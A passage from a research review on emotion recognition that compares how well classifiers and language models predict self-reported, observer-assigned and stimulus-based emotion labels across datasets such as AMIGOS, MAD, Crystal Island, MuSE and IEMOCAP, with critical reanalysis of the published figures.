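Suppose that the participant and the annotators all report the same underlying state, each with independent random error, and treat the alphas as correlations. The correlation between two equally good annotators is then the square of each one's correlation with the state, so each annotator's correlation with the state is √0.61, or 0.78. The correlation between an annotator and a participant is the product of their correlations with the state, so the participant's is 0.21 / 0.78, or 0.27. On these assumptions, participants would have to be far worse than strangers at reporting their own emotions. The delay may have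 made them less accurate, but a more likely explanation is that the annotators share a way of reading messages that the writers do not.

Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, measured one such shared tendency directly. In a survey of 403 people, respondents said that others usually underestimate how strongly they feel. In seven studies with 2,463 participants, people usually overestimated how strongly others felt, at least for negative emotions.

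In the first study, 201 Americans each read 20 short accounts of real events and rated ten of the writer's emotions from 1 to 7. They rated negative emotions 0.40 points higher on average than the writers did, while their ratings of positive emotions did not differ significantly from the writers' own. In the second, more than 1,200 Israelis watched videos of people telling personal stories and overrated the storytellers' negative emotions by 0.74 points and their positive ones by 0.11. In the third, 115 pairs of strangers talked online, and listeners overrated the storyteller's negative emotions by 0.67 points. Seeing the storyteller as well as hearing them made no significant difference.

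Genzer and colleagues considered whether listeners tend to give higher numbers in general. In another study with the same kind of conversation, they asked listeners to rate their own emotions, and these ratings were about as high as the storytellers'. The researchers took this as evidence against a general habit of using the top of the scale. This evidence is inconclusive, because we might expect listeners to feel less than the person the event happened to. A stronger argument is that storytellers and listeners came from the same pool of participants, so there is little reason for one group to use the scale differently.

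The scale's lower limit may also contribute to the overrating, because a writer who felt no guilt answers 1 and a reader who misjudges this can only go too high. But the readers did not overrate happiness and calm, which were presumably also low in many of the unpleasant stories, so the limit is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Genzer and colleagues treat self-report as the truth, but acknowledge that the storytellers may have understated their feelings, for example to seem resilient. They think this is unlikely to explain a pattern found in so many settings, since people sometimes exaggerate negative feelings too. The bias also does not appear everywhere. The IEMOCAP actors used the ends of the scales more than their listeners did, although these were ratings of performances.

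Whichever side is wrong, adding observers will not close the gap. If observers make independent errors around a shared bias, the expected squared difference between their average and the self-report is

bias² + variance / number of observers

This example uses the bias of 0.74 for negative emotions in videos and an invented standard deviation of 1.5 for individual observers. A single observer is typically off by about 1.67 points (the square root of the formula's result). Averaging five observers reduces the error to 1.00, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.80, but it cannot fall below 0.74 however many observers are added. As the groups get larger, the averages from different groups still agree more closely with each other.

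Researchers who have some self-reports could estimate a constant bias and subtract it. They would need separate corrections for positive and negative emotions, and probably for different settings. This method would not correct category errors, such as mistaking relief for gratitude.

### What raises or lowers agreement

The best evidence is on how the information observers receive affects agreement, because researchers have varied it experimentally. In *Unimodal and Multimodal Human Perception of Naturalistic Non-Basic Affective States*, D'Mello, Dowell and Graesser (2013) showed untrained observers recordings of people using a computer tutor. The observers got the face, the speech, the context of the session, or some combination of these. Agreement was low, with kappas between 0.03 and 0.18. Observers agreed less with the learner than with each other, but combining channels improved agreement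 with the learner more. The channels carried much of the same information overall, and for some emotions a combination reduced agreement.

Truong, Neerincx and van Leeuwen (2008), in *Assessing agreement of observer- and self-annotations in spontaneous multimodal emotion data*, found that people playing a multiplayer video game agreed with observers somewhat less, on average, than the observers agreed with each other. Observers rated the players' valence and arousal from sound, picture, both, or both with the game context. Agreement among observers ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 and was usually higher when they had more channels.

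Hoque and colleagues used eight-second clips from ten of the AutoTutor sessions, showing only moments on which the two trained judges had agreed. Three new coders saw the clips in random order and matched the judges' labels with kappas of 0.25 to 0.38. Hoque and colleagues called this below chance because the raw agreement, 38% to 50%, was less than the 51% they expected from the frequency of each label. By kappa, however, the coders did better than chance. Their agreement was lower than the judges', which fits the idea that context matters, but the coders were also different people, and none of these figures involves the learners' own reports.

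Agreement probably also depends on how visibly the person expresses the emotion. In the AutoTutor study, agreement between learners and judges roughly doubled at the voluntary pauses, although the selection of moments may explain part of the increase. Actors make emotions visible on purpose, so we would expect observers' labels to match actors' own reports better than those of people behaving naturally. Comparing IEMOCAP, which used actors, with AutoTutor, which did not, does not test this, because the two also differ in their emotion categories, their raters and what the self-report refers to.

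The case for scales over categories rests mainly on IEMOCAP, where the same scenes have both kinds of label. With scales, raters don't have to choose between "angry" and "irritated", which is a good reason to expect closer agreement. But the rescaling may account for some of the similarity between the actors' and listeners' ratings, and the debaters and observers in K-EmoCon agreed poorly on scales too.

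The evidence on whether acquaintance matters is even weaker. Genzer and colleagues had 100 couples who had recently become parents rate their own and their partner's emotions every evening for three weeks. The partners overrated each other's negative emotions by only 0.06 points, and the effect was not significant in a second sample of 80 couples. Knowing someone well may reduce the bias, but the couples rated general mood, while the strangers rated emotions about a particular story. Genzer and colleagues note that this difference could have made the effect smaller. K-EmoCon cannot be used to test acquaintance either, because Park and colleagues did not record how well the debaters knew each other. A fair test would have close friends and strangers judge the same person in the same episode.

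## Which kind of label do classifiers predict best on the same recordings?

Observers and the people they watch often give different labels, so a classifier's score depends on whose label counts as right. A fair comparison keeps the people, signals and classifier the same and changes only the label. Few studies come close to this. In most of them, classifiers predicted observer or stimulus labels better than self-reports. The gap ranged from almost nothing to 50 percentage points, and the largest gap is the hardest to explain.

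### Film viewers in AMIGOS

The AMIGOS dataset has all three kinds of label. Forty people watched 16 short film clips while sensors recorded their brain activity, heartbeat and skin conductance. Researchers had chosen the clips for high or low valence and arousal. The viewers rated their own feelings after each clip, and three observers later rated the viewers' feelings from videos of their faces.

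In *Annotation Matters*, Hao-Chun Yang and Chi-Chun Lee (2019) used these recordings to train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold. They tested how well it separated high from low ratings for people left out of training. Guessing would give a UAR of 0.5. With all the signals, the classifier's UAR for arousal was 0.690 on observer labels, 0.650 on stimulus labels and 0.587 on self-reports. For valence, the figures were much closer, at 0.644, 0.633 and 0.613 in the same order.

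Forty people and 16 clips give at most 640 recordings. If these were independent and the two classes equally common, a UAR of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.02 (√(0.65 × 0.35 / 640)). By this rough estimate, the valence results are too close to rank, but the gap of 0.103 between observer labels and self-reports of arousal is too large to be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because recordings of the same person or the same clip resemble each other.

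The ranking of label types for valence also depends on how researchers turn ratings into classes. The figures above come from splitting ratings at each person's own mean. When Yang and Lee used one threshold for everyone, UAR for self-reported valence rose to 0.637, just above the 0.633 for stimulus labels.

Yang and Lee tested classifiers on new people but not on new clips, so a classifier could have predicted the stimulus label by recognising the film. This should help most with stimulus labels, yet classifiers still achieved the highest unweighted average recall (UAR) for arousal when predicting observer labels.

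Part of the observers' lead may come from their number. Each observer label averages three people's ratings, while each self-report is a single rating, and averaging cancels some random error. If single ratings have reliability r, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If the correlation between any two observers' ratings were 0.4, an invented figure, the average of three observers would have a reliability of 0.67. That average would be easier for a classifier to predict than a single viewer's rating, even if each observer were no more careful than the viewer. Training on one observer's ratings at a time would remove this advantage.

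Another possible explanation is that the classifier used facial muscle activity, which EEG electrodes on the forehead and temples pick up along with brain activity. The observers rated videos of the same faces, so a frown or a laugh could have changed both their label and the classifier's input. Muscle activity would have helped less in predicting the viewers' own ratings, because people can feel something without moving their faces.

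This is a hypothesis, and the results do not fit it especially well. Smiles are mainly a cue to valence, so muscle activity should have helped classifiers predict observers' valence labels at least as much as their arousal labels. But scores for observer labels exceeded those for self-report by 0.031 for valence and 0.103 for arousal. Excited people may move their faces more, which could explain the larger difference for arousal. Researchers could test the hypothesis by leaving out the EEG and checking whether heart and skin signals alone predict observer labels better than self-report.

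### The 50-point gap in MAD

Guo and colleagues found a much larger difference in MAD, their dataset of 18 people watching 16 clips. After each clip, the viewers chose one of seven emotions and rated its intensity. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier for each viewer on EEG from the first ten clips and tested it on the last six. They did this once with stimulus labels and once with self-reports.

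A support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached an accuracy of 0.888 on stimulus labels and 0.693 on self-reports with three classes (positive, negative and neutral). With four classes (happy, fearful, sad and neutral), the accuracies were 0.908 and 0.407. A simpler classifier, which gives each recording the label of the most similar training examples, had almost the same gaps between stimulus labels and self-reports.

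Guo and colleagues conclude that EEG responses to an outside stimulus are more consistent, and that self-reports vary with how people express, attend to and regulate their emotions. This explanation implies that stimulus labels and self-reports often conflict, but in their paper the two agree on 88.9% of samples. The conflicts on the other 11.1% are too few to produce a four-class accuracy of 0.407.

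Suppose first that the 88.9% agreement between self-reports and stimulus labels applies to the test recordings. The classifier trained on stimulus labels gets 9.2% of those labels wrong, and the self-report differs from the stimulus label on 11.1% of recordings. Even if no recording falls in both groups, the classifier's output matches the self-report on at least 79.7% of recordings. It would therefore predict self-reports about twice as well as the classifier trained on them, although its own training data included none.

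Guo and colleagues do not specify which samples the 88.9% covers, so it could describe all 288 recordings. If so, 32 recordings have conflicting labels. At worst, all 32 belong to the six test clips, which account for 108 recordings, so the labels conflict on 29.6% of the test set. The guaranteed match with self-report then falls to about 61%, still far above 0.407. With every conflict in the test clips, the two classifiers would also have had identical training labels, so they should have given much the same output.

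Under the assumptions above, the classifier trained on stimulus labels also did better on the recordings where the stimulus label and self-report agreed, which means both classifiers had the same correct answer. Its accuracy on these recordings must have been at least 0.87, compared with 0.479 for the classifier trained on self-reports.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. If 88.9% of the test recordings had matching labels and the classifier was right on 47.9% of those, its accuracy on the whole test set would be at least 42.6%, but the reported figure is 40.7%. Guo and colleagues may have retrained the classifier for the smaller set, averaged across people differently, or calculated the 88.9% on other recordings.

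The agreement rate of 0.889 for both three and four classes is also odd. The three-class version merges "fearful" and "sad" into "negative", so conflicts between those two no longer count. The rates can be equal only if no viewer reported sadness for a clip in the fearful class or fear for a clip in the sad class. That would be surprising, because the fearful class includes the two clips chosen for anger. If 0.889 is really the three-class rate, the four-class rate could be much lower, and label conflict could explain more of the gap.

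Conflicting labels are harder to rule out as the explanation for the three-class gap, and they might account for all of it. The guaranteed match with self-report is 77.7% if the agreement rate holds in the test set, but 59.2% in the worst case, and the reported 69.3% lies between the two.

Having few examples per class probably contributed to the low scores. Ten training clips divided among four classes leave two or three per class, and cutting each clip into shorter windows does not add new emotional episodes. The stimulus labels assign four clips to each class, but self-reports may be less balanced. A viewer who found one comedy dull might have had only one happy clip in training. However, the 18 viewers had 32 conflicts in total, fewer than two each on average, so most viewers' training sets should have been nearly the same for both kinds of label.

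Class balance also affects how to read the three-class scores. Eight of the 16 clips are negative, so a classifier that always predicted "negative" would be right half the time across the dataset. An accuracy of 0.693 is less impressive against that baseline than against the one third expected with three balanced classes. The baseline for the six test clips depends on which clips came last.

The split kept each trial entirely in the training set or the test set, but it may have put excerpts from the same film in both. The two excerpts from the comedy *Welcome To Sha-ma Town*, for example, are only 22 seconds apart in the film. If one was used for training and the other for testing, a classifier could have recognised the film. But recognising the film would also have predicted most self-reports, because they usually agree with the stimulus labels, so it does not explain why the classifiers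 trained on self-reports did so badly.

Guo and colleagues ran the same features and classifiers on four older datasets. With three classes, the support vector machine scored 0.745 on SEED's stimulus labels and between 0.429 and 0.672 on the self-reports in DEAP and DREAMER, depending on the dataset and whether it predicted valence or arousal. The pattern is similar to MAD's, but these datasets also differ in their people, films and equipment, so the type of label is only one possible cause of the difference in scores.

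Ten people assigned MAD's observer labels from video frames, but Guo and colleagues used these labels only to train classifiers on face images. Training the EEG classifiers on them as well would allow a three-way comparison like the one in AMIGOS.

### Two judges and many learners

*Automatic detection of learner's affect from conversational cues* (D'Mello, Craig and colleagues, 2008) avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single rating. It uses the AutoTutor sessions in which the learner, a peer and two trained judges had each labelled the same emotions. The researchers trained classifiers on features of the tutoring conversation, such as how long the learner took to reply and how good the answer was. Four versions of the training data each used one rater's labels, and three combined the labels of two or more raters.

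The classifiers predicted the judges' labels and the combined labels more accurately than the learners' or the peers' labels. The highest accuracy in distinguishing boredom, confusion, flow, frustration and neutral was 42%, where chance was 20%. Without neutral, it rose to 54%, where chance was 25%. These results date from 2008 and are a poor guide to what current classifiers could achieve, but the comparison between labels is still useful.

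Each judge's labels came from one person, so averaging cannot explain why the judges' labels were easier to predict. Facial muscle activity cannot explain it either, because the input was a record of the conversation. The peers were also observers, but their labels were harder to predict than the judges', so coming from an observer was not enough to make a label predictable.

A better explanation may be that each judge labelled every session, so a classifier trained on one judge's labels has to learn only how that person uses the word "frustration". The self-reports and the peers' labels came from many people, who may each have used it differently. The judges, who knew how tutoring conversations work, may also have relied on the same features as the classifier, for example by treating a long pause after a hint as confusion.

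This explanation could also apply to AMIGOS, where three people rated all the viewers but each viewer rated only themselves. Stimulus labels are even more uniform. To separate the effects of consistency and perspective, researchers would need many observers who each label one person.

### Bored pupils in Crystal Island

*Says Who?* (Zambrano et al., 2024) compared BROMP observations with self-reports from 124 middle-school pupils playing *Crystal Island*, a game in which they investigate a disease outbreak at a research station. Two certified observers made 1,716 observations in the classroom. Pupils gave 547 self-reports in reply to text messages from a character in the game, who asked how they felt, usually when they reached a milestone.

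In the same lessons, observers recorded concentration 82.2% of the time and boredom 4.7% of the time, while pupils reported being focused in 28.9% of their answers and bored in 31.7%. Part of this difference may come from timing, because observers followed a fixed rotation while most messages arrived at milestones. A pupil who has just finished a task may well be less absorbed than one in the middle of it.

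Zambrano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each emotion, using the game's log of what pupils had read, tested and visited, and a survey of the video games they liked. They tested the detectors on pupils left out of training. The table gives two measures, AUC and kappa. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment with the emotion than to one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike AUC, kappa depends directly on how common the emotion is, so the researchers also trained detectors on a smaller set of observations in which each emotion was roughly as common as in the self-reports.

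| Emotion | Self-report (AUC / kappa) | All BROMP observations (AUC / kappa) | BROMP with matched proportions (AUC / kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.47 |
| Concentration | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.60 / 0.19 |
| Confusion | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.21 |
| Delight | 0.76 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| Frustration | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.70 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 0.27 |

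The advantage of observers' labels over self-report is clearest for boredom. Kappa was 0.47 for the observers' labels, against 0.21 for self-report, but only after matching the proportions. With all the observations, kappa for the observers' labels was 0.20, slightly below the figure for self-report, although AUC was 0.80 both times. AUC is the safer guide here, and it was still 0.13 higher for the observers' labels than for self-report.

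In the matched comparison, classifiers also predicted observers' labels better for delight and frustration, but the observers had recorded delight only 23 times, too few to trust the delight result. For confusion, classifiers predicted both kinds of label almost equally well.

Concentration was the exception, with an AUC of 0.67 for self-report and 0.60 for the matched observations. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that observers may have labelled some other states as concentration. A confused pupil staring at the screen can look absorbed. But the matching may be responsible, since it cut the number of concentration observations from 1,411 to 125. With all the observations, the AUC was 0.67, the same as for self-report.

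Detectors trained on self-report used pupils' video game preferences more often (six times) than those trained on all the BROMP observations (three times). Zambrano and colleagues suspect that self-reports reflect lasting interests and motivation more, while observers record what is happening in the moment. A pupil who dislikes this sort of game may answer "bored" when an observer would see confusion.

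The researchers applied both sets of detectors to the same 15,964 twenty-second stretches of play and found little correlation between their outputs. The correlation was only 0.09 between the two boredom detectors and 0.01 between the two confusion detectors. The self-report detector for boredom correlated more strongly with the BROMP detector for confusion (0.17) than with the one for boredom.

Zambrano and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' output was related to learning and motivation. Pupils with higher scores on the self-report boredom detector tended to have less confidence in their ability in science (correlation −0.29) and less interest in the activity (−0.31). For the BROMP boredom detector, the correlation with interest was similar (−0.27), but the correlation with confidence was weaker and not significant (−0.14).

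Only the BROMP detector correlated significantly with learning gains, at −0.39 against −0.23 for the self-report detector. But just 46 pupils had data on learning gains, too few to distinguish the two correlations. Both detectors seem to capture something that matters to pupils, and the BROMP detector's higher AUC did not come with a stronger link to interest.

### Conversations with an assigned mood

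*Automated classification of conversation valence and arousal using autonomic nervous system responses* (Chatterjee, Miller and colleagues, 2026) kept the label fixed and varied the information used to predict it. In the experiment, 51 pairs of acquaintances held four conversations of four minutes each, on topics they had chosen themselves. They were told to agree enthusiastically, agree mildly, disagree vehemently or disagree mildly. These assigned scenarios, a kind of stimulus label, served as the ground truth.

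Classifiers using heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and skin temperature identified the scenario 51.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human raters who watched the videos were right 69.6% of the time. Classifiers using the questionnaires that both participants filled in after each conversation were right 79.5% of the time. Adding the bodily signals raised this to 82.5%, but the increase was not significant.

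Self-report was the best predictor of the scenario here, not the label that classifiers predicted best. The participants had an advantage over the raters because they knew the instructions when they filled in the questionnaires. Someone told to disagree vehemently could report an unpleasant, heated conversation without feeling upset. The classifiers also combined two people's answers to several questions, whereas most videos had a single rater.

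The participants' answers suggest that the scenarios did not always produce the intended feelings. On a nine-point valence scale illustrated with cartoon figures, the average was 8.4 for enthusiastic agreement but 4.4 for vehement disagreement, which is close to the middle. Many people apparently found the arguments only slightly unpleasant, or even fun. The two partners' ratings of an argument also differed by 2.4 points on average, although both partners had the same scenario label.

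Raters made only three errors about valence in 204 conversations. Nearly all their other errors came from confusing lively conversations with calm ones. Two raters judging the same conversation agreed 76.5% of the time, slightly more often than a rater's answer matched the assigned scenario.

Chatterjee and colleagues excluded five pairs who had not followed the instructions, mostly by failing to be negative. They identified possible cases partly by looking for questionnaires that did not match the scenario, so the exclusions make self-reports and scenarios agree more closely than they would among all participants, but the effect is limited. Even if the questionnaire classifiers had misjudged every conversation by these five pairs, accuracy would have been about 72% instead of 79.5%.

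The result for bodily signals is probably too high. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of 27,000 combinations of methods that first classify valence and then arousal, and they compared the combinations on the same pairs they used for the final score. They call the study exploratory for this reason. Classifying all four scenarios in one step, with only 30 combinations to choose from, gave 41.7%. Correcting the result for bodily signals would widen the gap between them and the other two sources.

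They did not train the bodily-signal classifiers on the participants' ratings or the raters' labels. Doing so would show whether bodily signals match the assigned scenario more closely than they match the feelings people report. Yang and Lee made this comparison with film viewers.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out the conversation study because its ground truth stayed the same. The figures for *Crystal Island* use the matched observations. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the measures and the number of classes differ.

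| Dataset and input | Target | Measure | Stimulus label | Observer label | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGOS, brain, heart and skin | High or low arousal | UAR | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0.587 |
| AMIGOS, brain, heart and skin | High or low valence | UAR | 0.633 | 0.644 | 0.613 (0.637 with a shared threshold) |
| MAD, EEG | Three classes | Accuracy | 0.888 | – | 0.693 |
| MAD, EEG | Four classes | Accuracy | 0.908 | – | 0.407 |
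| AutoTutor, conversation features | Learning emotions | Accuracy | – | Higher for trained judges than for peers | Lower than for trained judges |
| *Crystal Island*, game log | Boredom | AUC | – | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| *Crystal Island*, game log | Concentration | AUC | – | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Self-report has the lowest score in most rows, across bodily signals, conversations and game logs. Stimulus and observer labels appear together only in AMIGOS, so the evidence that observer labels are the easiest to predict comes from one dataset and mainly concerns arousal. All these studies used small, conventional classifiers. A more powerful model might narrow the gaps, for example by learning how different people use a rating scale, or widen them by recognising film clips better.

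### What a higher score reveals about the label

If researchers have kept the test data separate and ruled out shortcuts, a high score shows that the input contains information about whatever the label records. It also shows that the procedure or people who assigned the labels were reasonably consistent.

A high score does not show that the label records a feeling. In *Crystal Island*, the classifier predicted observed boredom from the log better than it predicted reported boredom. However, a pupil can feel bored while clicking busily, or sit idle while thinking hard. If observers and the classifier both rely on visible activity, they will agree in these cases and both be wrong.

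A low score is just as ambiguous, because the self-reports may contain a lot of error or may accurately record something that barely affects the input. The conversation study illustrates the second possibility, although with scenarios instead of feelings. The scenario could be identified far more often from the questionnaires than from the bodily signals, so the scenarios differed in ways that participants could report but the classifiers could not recover from the sensors. An easier label would have raised the score without making the sensors more informative about those differences.

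Developers should therefore not choose a label because a classifier predicts it better. The UARs of 0.690 for observed arousal and 0.587 for reported arousal are results on two different tasks. The 0.690 does not show how well that classifier predicts how aroused viewers feel, which researchers can only learn by comparing its output with what the viewers reported.

K-EmoCon would allow a fairer test of whether perspective makes a label easier to predict. Park and colleagues designed it partly to study how labels from several perspectives could improve automatic recognition. The same students rated both themselves and their partners, so neither kind of label benefits from averaging or from having one judge rate everyone. If classifiers predicted the partners' labels better from the debaters' bodily signals, the outside view would be a likely cause. If they predicted both about equally well,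 the better results for observers' labels in the other datasets would more likely come from having a few people label everything. However, most ratings in K-EmoCon are close to neutral, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

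## Can observers' labels or language models stand in for self-report?

Developers who want a classifier to recognise feelings rarely have enough self-reports to train it. Most large datasets have only observer labels, including MSP-Podcast, the biggest of the speech datasets described so far. The main reason is that observers can label any old recording, whereas a self-report has to come from the person in it. Self-report can even cost less. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of language models with 1,000 samples labelled by the people who had the emotions, each self-report cost £4.20 and each observer's label £1.68. But the samples with observer labels had five observers each, so observer labels cost £8.40 per sample, twice as much as self-report.

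Developers train on observer labels and hope the classifier will also match what people say they feel. Language models could also substitute for self-report, since they can label a text without special training. Researchers can check both against the few datasets in which people labelled their own emotions.

### Gamers and actors

Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2009), in *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, trained two systems on the voices of people playing a shooting game in teams. After playing, the 28 players watched the footage and rated their own valence and arousal every ten seconds. Three observers rated each of 2,400 short stretches of speech. On players left out of training, the system trained and tested on observers' ratings reached correlations of 0.55 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. The system trained and tested on the players' own ratings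 reached only 0.25 and 0.18.

The comparison favoured the observers because they could replay each clip and their three ratings were averaged, whereas the players had to rate without pausing. Each player also rated only themselves, while the same six observers rated everyone.

Truong and colleagues did not test the observer-trained system on the players' ratings, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The observers' average correlated with the players' ratings at 0.33 for arousal and 0.41 for valence. If the system learned about the players' ratings only through the observers, its correlation with those ratings would be 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18 for arousal and 0.41 × 0.41 = 0.17 for valence. That is worse than training on self-reports for arousal but almost the same for valence, where using observer labels might have made very little difference.

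In *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion*, Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost (2016) found that classifiers did not generally do worse on self-reported labels than on listeners' labels in IEMOCAP. They used 967 turns that both the actors and the listeners had labelled, and scored classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned emotions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct emotions that the classifier finds). With voice and facial movement together, a simple classifier scored 0.574 on the actors' labels and 0.534 on the listeners'. With voice alone, it scored 0.477 on the actors' labels and 0.492 on the listeners'.

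The actors chose slightly more emotions per turn, which may have raised the F1 score for their labels, because common labels are easier to predict. They were also rating performances, and their labels were already close to the listeners'. When Zhang and colleagues trained one model on both the actors' and the listeners' labels and gave it better features, the scores rose to 0.588 and 0.585, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the listeners' labels.

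### From podcasts to monologues

El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on MSP-Podcast's observer labels, then compared the models' output with self-reports in two other datasets. One was IEMOCAP, where the actors had rated each turn retrospectively. The other was MuSE (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019, *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*), which contains recordings of 28 people at the University of Michigan, made during final exams and again afterwards. The speakers answered questions such as whom they would most like as a dinner guest, or what had once embarrassed them, and rated their valence and arousal straight after each answer. Crowd workers later rated the answers in segments of about 12 seconds, with eight workers per segment.

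Each row of the table gives the CCC for one podcast-trained model. WavLM takes the audio as input and Longformer takes the transcript. For MuSE, the last column compares each speaker's rating with the observers' average over the whole answer.

| Dataset and scale | Model | Model and observers | Model and self-report | Observers and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | WavLM | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
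| MuSE, valence | Longformer | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | WavLM | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | WavLM | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The model's arousal output for MuSE matched the observers' ratings fairly well but hardly matched the speakers' own. A better model of the same kind would not have helped, because the observers' ratings did not match the speakers' either (segment by segment, the CCC was −0.04). A constant difference between the two sets of ratings cannot alone explain the negative value, because it pulls the CCC towards 0 without changing its sign. If anything, speakers who sounded more excited were slightly more likely to report feeling calm.

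In MuSE, the model's valence predictions were about as close to the speakers' self-reports as the observers' labels were, so the labels seem to have limited the model. In IEMOCAP, the observers' valence labels were much closer to the actors' self-reports than the model's predictions were, so a better model trained on observer labels could still come much closer to self-report.

El-Tawil and colleagues think that observers match self-reports better in IEMOCAP than in MuSE because IEMOCAP's actors gave their self-reports afterward, while watching recordings of themselves. That is plausible, since an actor watching a recording is partly an observer too. But comparing the two datasets can't show whether this is the cause, because IEMOCAP's speakers were also acting and rated turns of about four seconds, whereas MuSE has one self-report for about two minutes of speech.

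Adding some self-reports to the training data did not reliably help. After further training on the IEMOCAP actors' self-ratings, Longformer's CCC for valence in MuSE rose from 0.317 to 0.342, but WavLM's fell from 0.258 to 0.040. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the drop to the acting, from which the audio model may have learned vocal habits that people don't have when they talk about their own lives.

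Giving observers more context brought their labels only slightly closer to self-report. Jaiswal and colleagues had crowd workers rate the MuSE segments either in random order or in the order the speaker had said them. Hearing the segments in the original order brought the ratings 0.06 to 0.15 points closer to the speakers' own, while the average distance was more than a point. The workers also agreed slightly less with each other. A project that chose its procedure by inter-rater reliability would therefore have picked the random order, even though it gave labels further from self-report.

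### When the content matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues suspected that people show their feelings more openly when they talk about something important to them. They had the language model gpt-oss-20B score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance to the speaker, based on questions such as whether the events were real or hypothetical. They calculated the CCC for valence at each level.

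At level 5, gpt-oss-20B's own valence ratings reached a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' reports in MuSE and 0.7 with the actors' in IEMOCAP. At level 4, the CCC was 0.49 in MuSE and 0.65 in IEMOCAP. At levels 1 and 2, it was close to 0 in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

The same language model selected the samples and achieved the best result on them. It may have given high significance scores to the passages that were easiest for it to interpret. This can't be the whole explanation, because two models trained on observer labels did not do significantly worse than gpt-oss-20B at level 5 in MuSE. El-Tawil and colleagues checked a tenth of the significance scores by hand for obvious errors but did not ask the speakers how much the subject mattered to them.

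Another difficulty is that the CCC depends on how widely the labels vary. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and are unrelated to the speakers' ratings. The CCC is 0.33 if those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.89 if they have a standard deviation of 2, although the errors are no smaller. People who talk about dinner guests may all report a fairly neutral mood, while people who describe a great success or a humiliation use both ends of the scale. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 in MuSE and −0.14 in IEMOCAP), but this does not rule out a wider spread of ratings for significant content, which could be very pleasant about as often as very unpleasant. Comparing the average error in points at each level of significance would show whether the models really become more accurate.

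Even if they don't, the significance score could be useful because it needs only a transcript. Developers could calculate it for a new speaker and ignore the valence output when the score is low. El-Tawil and colleagues did not report arousal results by significance because the models were too unreliable on arousal.

### Posts labelled by their authors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared how well people and language models matched writers' own emotion labels for text. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models also labelled every post: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash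 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the writer's labels, averaging the results over the emotions.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar people | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three dissimilar people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three groups did poorly. On at least half of the posts, the dissimilar group's majority vote included none of the author's emotions. One author's post introduced a new pet dove and included a smiley. The author labeled it with love, excitement and optimism, which a reader could hardly work out from the text.

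The models' lead comes entirely from recall. The emotions they assigned were correct no more often than those similar people assigned, but they found many more of the emotions the authors had chosen. This advantage is real, since adding emotions at random would have lowered their precision.

But the voting probably exaggerates this difference. Suppose an author chooses joy, love and excitement, and three readers each choose a different one of these. Every reader is right, but no emotion gets two votes, so the group's recall is zero. Five models that all choose joy and excitement get a recall of two thirds. Li and colleagues found that the models generally agreed with each other more than the people did, so voting would have removed fewer of the models' labels. Similar readers scored individually had an average recall of 0.39, well above the group's 0.29, although the two figures average over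 different things. Comparing one person with one model would be fairer.

Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. People similar to the author did better than dissimilar people, but by only 0.04 in F1.

Li and colleagues asked authors to select the emotions they believed their post expressed, which is not quite a self-report of feeling. An author who was miserable while writing a cheerful birthday message could correctly choose "joy". The study therefore measures how well readers recover what authors meant to convey, or think they conveyed. What authors felt may be even harder to recover. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) describes a dataset of social media posts with separate labels for the emotion the author experienced, the one the author expressed and the one readers perceived.

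### Words that authors used for themselves

People often name their feelings without being asked. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used such statements to build EXPRESS, a benchmark of about 33,700 Reddit posts covering 251 emotion words. They searched for phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word, then hid that word and had 14 language models fill it in.

GPT-4o did best overall, giving the writer's exact word 36.4% of the time when shown four similar posts as examples. Many misses were near-synonyms, such as "grateful" for "thankful", so Shu and colleagues also compared the words' associations with eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. By this measure, GPT-4o matched 43.6% of the time. Without examples, it found the exact word 31.3% of the time, no better than RoBERTa (31.8%), a far smaller model from 2019. RoBERTa was trained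 to fill in hidden words, so the benchmark partly measures skill at guessing wording. The posts had been public for up to 15 years, and some may have been in the models' training data with the emotion word in place.

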